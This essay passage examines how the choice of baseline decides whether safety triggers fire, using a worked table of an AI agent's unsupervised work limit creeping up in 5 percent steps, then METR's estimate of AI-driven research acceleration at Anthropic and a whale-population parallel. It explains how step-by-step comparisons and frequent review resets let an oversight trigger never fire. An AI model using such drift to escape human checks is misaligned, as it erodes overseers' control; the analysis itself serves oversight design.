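Even a perfect series of measurements protects people only if the person making the decision compares the right two points. Suppose that an agent may work for 100 minutes before a human checks it, that its developer raises this limit ten times, by 5 percent each time, and that a rise of more than 25 percent triggers a special investigation. After the ten increases, the limit is 163 minutes, a rise of 63 percent. There are at least three ways to choose the baseline for the 25 percent threshold.

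| Step | Limit in minutes | Rise since the last step | Rise since the last full review | Rise since the original state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% (trigger, then reset) | 28% (trigger) |
| 6 | 134 | 5% | 5% | 34% (still over) |
| 9 | 155 | 5% | 22% | 55% (still over) |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 28% (trigger, then reset) | 63% (still over) |

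A developer who compares each step only with the one before never investigates, however long the series goes on. Chains of medical devices can drift in this way.

Up to step 5, comparing with the last full review works as well as comparing with the original state. At step 10, the investigators see a rise of 28 percent since the last full review, the same rise their predecessors saw at step 5, and they may well reach the same decision. They would have to combine the two reviews to find the total rise of 63 percent.

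Frequent reviews can also disable the rule. If the developer holds a routine full review after every fourth step, the baseline resets each time the rise reaches 22 percent, and the trigger never fires. This is harmless only if each routine review is as thorough as the investigation would have been.

Measuring against the original state has the opposite problem, because the trigger stays on from step 5 onwards, and people learn to ignore an alarm that never stops or ask to have it removed. A better approach would be to keep the original baseline and set several thresholds in advance, say at 25, 50 and 100 percent. The second would then trigger at step 9, and the investigators would see that the limit had risen by 55 percent since the start. A developer should probably use both comparisons, since the last review shows what is new and the original state shows how much has changed overall.

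### Anthropic's line and METR's estimate

Anthropic came close to a real trigger in 2026. In August, it said that its models hadn't reached its new threshold for automated research, which was two years of progress in one year. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, and that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

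METR took the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its reference. This choice was important because if a company has been moving at double speed for a year, this quarter looks much like the last one, and only a comparison with the older period reveals the acceleration.

The estimate didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Even when a threshold is set in advance, someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets it.

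Outsiders couldn't easily make that decision themselves. Mowshowitz notes that, from the publicly released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. That argument is harder to make once the internal models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. So a good long-run record exists, but the people who need it to correct their baseline can't read most of it.

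### Choosing a baseline, and acting on it

Someone has to choose where a fixed baseline starts. METR's three doubling times all come from one set of data, but growth measured from 2024 is more than twice as fast as growth measured from 2019, and neither year is the natural starting point.

Whale biologists have had the same argument. In 2003, Joe Roman and Stephen Palumbi used genetic diversity to estimate that about 240,000 humpbacks had lived in the North Atlantic before whaling, when the usual estimate was nearer 20,000. Under a procedure drawn up by the International Whaling Commission, a stock could be hunted only if it was above 54 percent of its original size. With about 10,000 humpbacks alive, the stock had almost reached that threshold by the old baseline, but by the new one it had to grow thirteenfold. Later genetic work cut the estimate by about half, which still leaves the stock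 far below the threshold. This is a clear case of a restored baseline that would reverse a decision about hunting, though it didn't reverse one in practice because a ban on commercial whaling was already in force.

An old baseline can also stop being useful, so developers sometimes need to rewrite their triggers, as Anthropic has done. They could preserve the record by reporting new systems against both the old and new triggers for a few years.

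Records can change what people believe. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her median forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". Because she had written down a number and a range, she couldn't tell herself that she had expected this all along. She also went back to check her forecast, which most people won't do.

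Decisions that changed because someone looked at an old baseline are harder to find. Less than four weeks after METR's assessment, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, but Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, and the assessment may not have influenced the decision.

METR's chart does seem to have affected other decisions, in a way that people worried about AI autonomy may not like. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the chart doesn't measure whether it could. These executives had noticed how far AI had come and concluded that they should hand more over to it.
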